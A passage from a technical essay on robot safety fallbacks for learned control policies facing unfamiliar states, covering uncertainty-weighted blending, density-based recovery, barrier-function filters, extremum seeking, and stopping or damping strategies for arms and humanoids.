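On unfamiliar goals, the policy alone often made the arm collide with itself or move erratically. These failures were not output blow-up, because the policy's actions were bounded between −1 and 1. The software scaled them to at most 1.74 rad/s and sent them to the arm 100 times a second, so no single command could turn a joint by more than about 0.017 radian before the next one arrived. These limits on action size did not prevent the failures.

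The fusion succeeded exactly as often as the classical controller, so its advantage was the one-third increase in manipulability. In a second experiment, a wheeled robot drove two routes through a cluttered office. The policy alone collided on both routes. The fusion completed them in 135 and 117 seconds, about half the time the classical controller needed.

Although the experiments used bounded actions, the formula shows what would happen with unbounded ones. Suppose the ensemble's standard deviation is a fixed fraction r of its mean. The policy then contributes

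m_p/(1 + (r·m_p/s_c)²)

to the blended action. This has the same shape as the gain of damped least squares: it rises to a peak of s_c/(2r) and then falls toward zero. With s_c = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the policy never contributes more than 0.3, however large its output becomes. But if the policies nearly agree on a wrong answer, with r = 0.01, the peak is 15. The blended action therefore still needs a limit.

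Rana and colleagues point out that blending can be dangerous when both controllers are confident but call for opposite actions, as in the example of the post. Their ensemble was also uncertain at the start of familiar movements, perhaps because several routes to the goal were possible, so high variance doesn't always mean an unfamiliar input. The tests covered only movement through free space. The classical controller also has a weakness, since an undamped pseudoinverse produces extreme joint speeds near a singularity.

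### Returning to familiar states

Another kind of fallback moves the robot back to states that the policy knows. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, did this for an arm that sees its surroundings through a fixed camera. They trained a network E to convert each image s into a point in space, so that moving the hand by a moves the point by the same amount:

E(s′) = E(s) + a

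where s′ is the image after the movement. A second network estimates the density ρ of the demonstrations around each point. The direction in which ρ rises fastest is then also a hand movement that leads back toward the demonstrations. The robot blends this movement with the policy's action and gives it more weight as the density falls.

On a real arm that had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one, recovery raised the success rate from 25% to 55% in 20 trials. When the team displaced the hand at the start, success rose from 10% to 70%. In a pushing task, recovery made almost no difference, raising success from 20% to 25%.

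The printed formula gives the policy a weight of

w = 1/(1 + e^(−(ρ + 2)/0.5))

with the team's settings. A density can't be negative, so w could never fall below 0.98 and recovery would hardly act. The team presumably used the logarithm of the density, which can be strongly negative. This choice also affects the size of the recovery movement. For a bell-shaped density, the gradient of the density itself fades to almost nothing a few standard deviations away, so a robot far from the data would get no help. The gradient of the logarithm grows in proportion to the distance, so the recovery action could itself blow up and would need a clip. The method as tested handles only changes in the hand's position, without rotation, and the direct way back to the data may lead through an obstacle.

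It may be better to keep the robot from leaving familiar states. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) trains a control barrier function B to be positive on states from safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere. No examples of unsafe states were available, so the method generates substitutes. It starts from a demonstrated state, chooses actions that a policy imitating the demonstrator would be unlikely to take, and predicts the next state with a learned model of the robot's motion. During use, B is the barrier in the same kind of filter as before.

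In a simulated driving test, the command was always to go straight at constant speed through a corridor with four corners. Without a filter, the car was touching a wall 81% of the time. The barrier filter reduced this to 1.6%. A filter that only rejected actions with low density reduced it to 8.8% at its strictest setting, and changed the commands far more than the barrier filter did. A filter based on disagreement among several motion models reduced it only to about 79% at best. The barrier filter probably did better largely because it looks ahead, and the car has to start turning before it reaches a corner.

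The whole calculation took less than 5 milliseconds, which fits within a 20-millisecond control step. The barrier conditions hold only approximately because training enforces them at a finite number of points, so Castañeda and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee. They tested the method only in simulation.

Bounded extremum seeking needs no demonstrations and no model of the robot. It makes each joint wobble slightly and uses a measured cost J, such as the distance to a safe pose, to find the direction that reduces the cost. For one joint, the commanded speed is

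q̇ = √(αω) · cos(ωt + kJ)

where ω is the frequency of the wobble, and α and k are positive constants. If the wobble is fast enough, the joint drifts at −kα/2 times the slope of J, which reduces the cost. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the commanded speed can't exceed √(αω) for any finite J. With ω = 30 rad/s and α = 0.003, the limit is 0.3 rad/s and the wobble is about 0.01 radian to either side.

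A hybrid controller could use a learned policy for fast movement on familiar inputs and extremum seeking for slow corrections on unfamiliar ones. Unlike density ascent, extremum seeking would need no separate clip to bound its commands. It can't look ahead as a barrier filter does, and it is too slow to catch a falling robot because it needs several oscillations to make any progress.

### Stopping, damping and balance

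Stopping suits an arm fixed to a table. To stop it, the controller should hold the joints at their measured positions rather than at the policy's last targets, because a distant target would keep the motors pushing hard. Cutting motor power removes the torque at once, but an arm without brakes then falls under its own weight.

Stopping also takes time. A Franka joint moving at its speed limit turns another 0.34 radian before it stops, and a monitor that takes 40 milliseconds to respond adds about 0.1 radian.

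Damping is a softer alternative. The controller sets Kp to zero, which reduces the PD formula to τ = −Kd v. The motors then resist movement without pulling toward any target. The controller needs only the joint velocities, so it still works when the orientation sensor or a camera has failed. A damped joint doesn't hold a load. If gravity applies 30 newton-metres to a knee and Kd is 10, the knee can give way at up to 3 rad/s.

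A standing or walking humanoid can't safely stop in either way. If all its joints lock, it can topple like a rigid pole. With its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ankles, a lean of 1 degree beyond the point of balance would grow to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. If false alarms came every 20 seconds and the robot stopped at each one, it could fall three times a minute. Its fallback therefore has to be another controller that either keeps it balanced or lowers it to the ground in a controlled way.

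The one-number model of a falling robot, in which the deviation x grows by 20% per step, shows how quickly such a fallback has to act. The fallback can correct x by at most 0.7 per step, so it can recover only while x is below 3.5. If x is 0.5 when the policy starts to output zero, x reaches 3.1 after 10 steps and 3.7 after 11, so at 50 Hz the monitor has 0.2 seconds to hand over control. If the policy instead pushes the wrong way with a strength of 0.7, x reaches 3.4 after three steps and 4.8 after four, which leaves 60 milliseconds. A range check fits within that time and a 40-millisecond density score barely does, but sampling 256 plans takes 1.45 seconds, which is too long.

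Like a safety filter, the fallback may depend on the faulty sensor, so an alarm from a range check should also determine which fallback the robot uses.

If control returns to the policy as soon as the score drops below the threshold, the robot may switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback. The fallback brings the robot back to a familiar state, the policy takes it out again, and each switch can cause a jump in the command. Requiring the score to stay low for a second or two before returning control prevents rapid switching. Starting each controller from the robot's measured position reduces the jumps.

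Damping would probably have been a good fallback for DeREK, a humanoid that was hanging from a crane, because the crane carried its weight. The same response would make a standing robot collapse. The controller therefore has to detect whether the feet are on the ground before it selects a fallback. A robot like FFTAI's, whose policy receives no foot-contact signal, would need another way to detect this.
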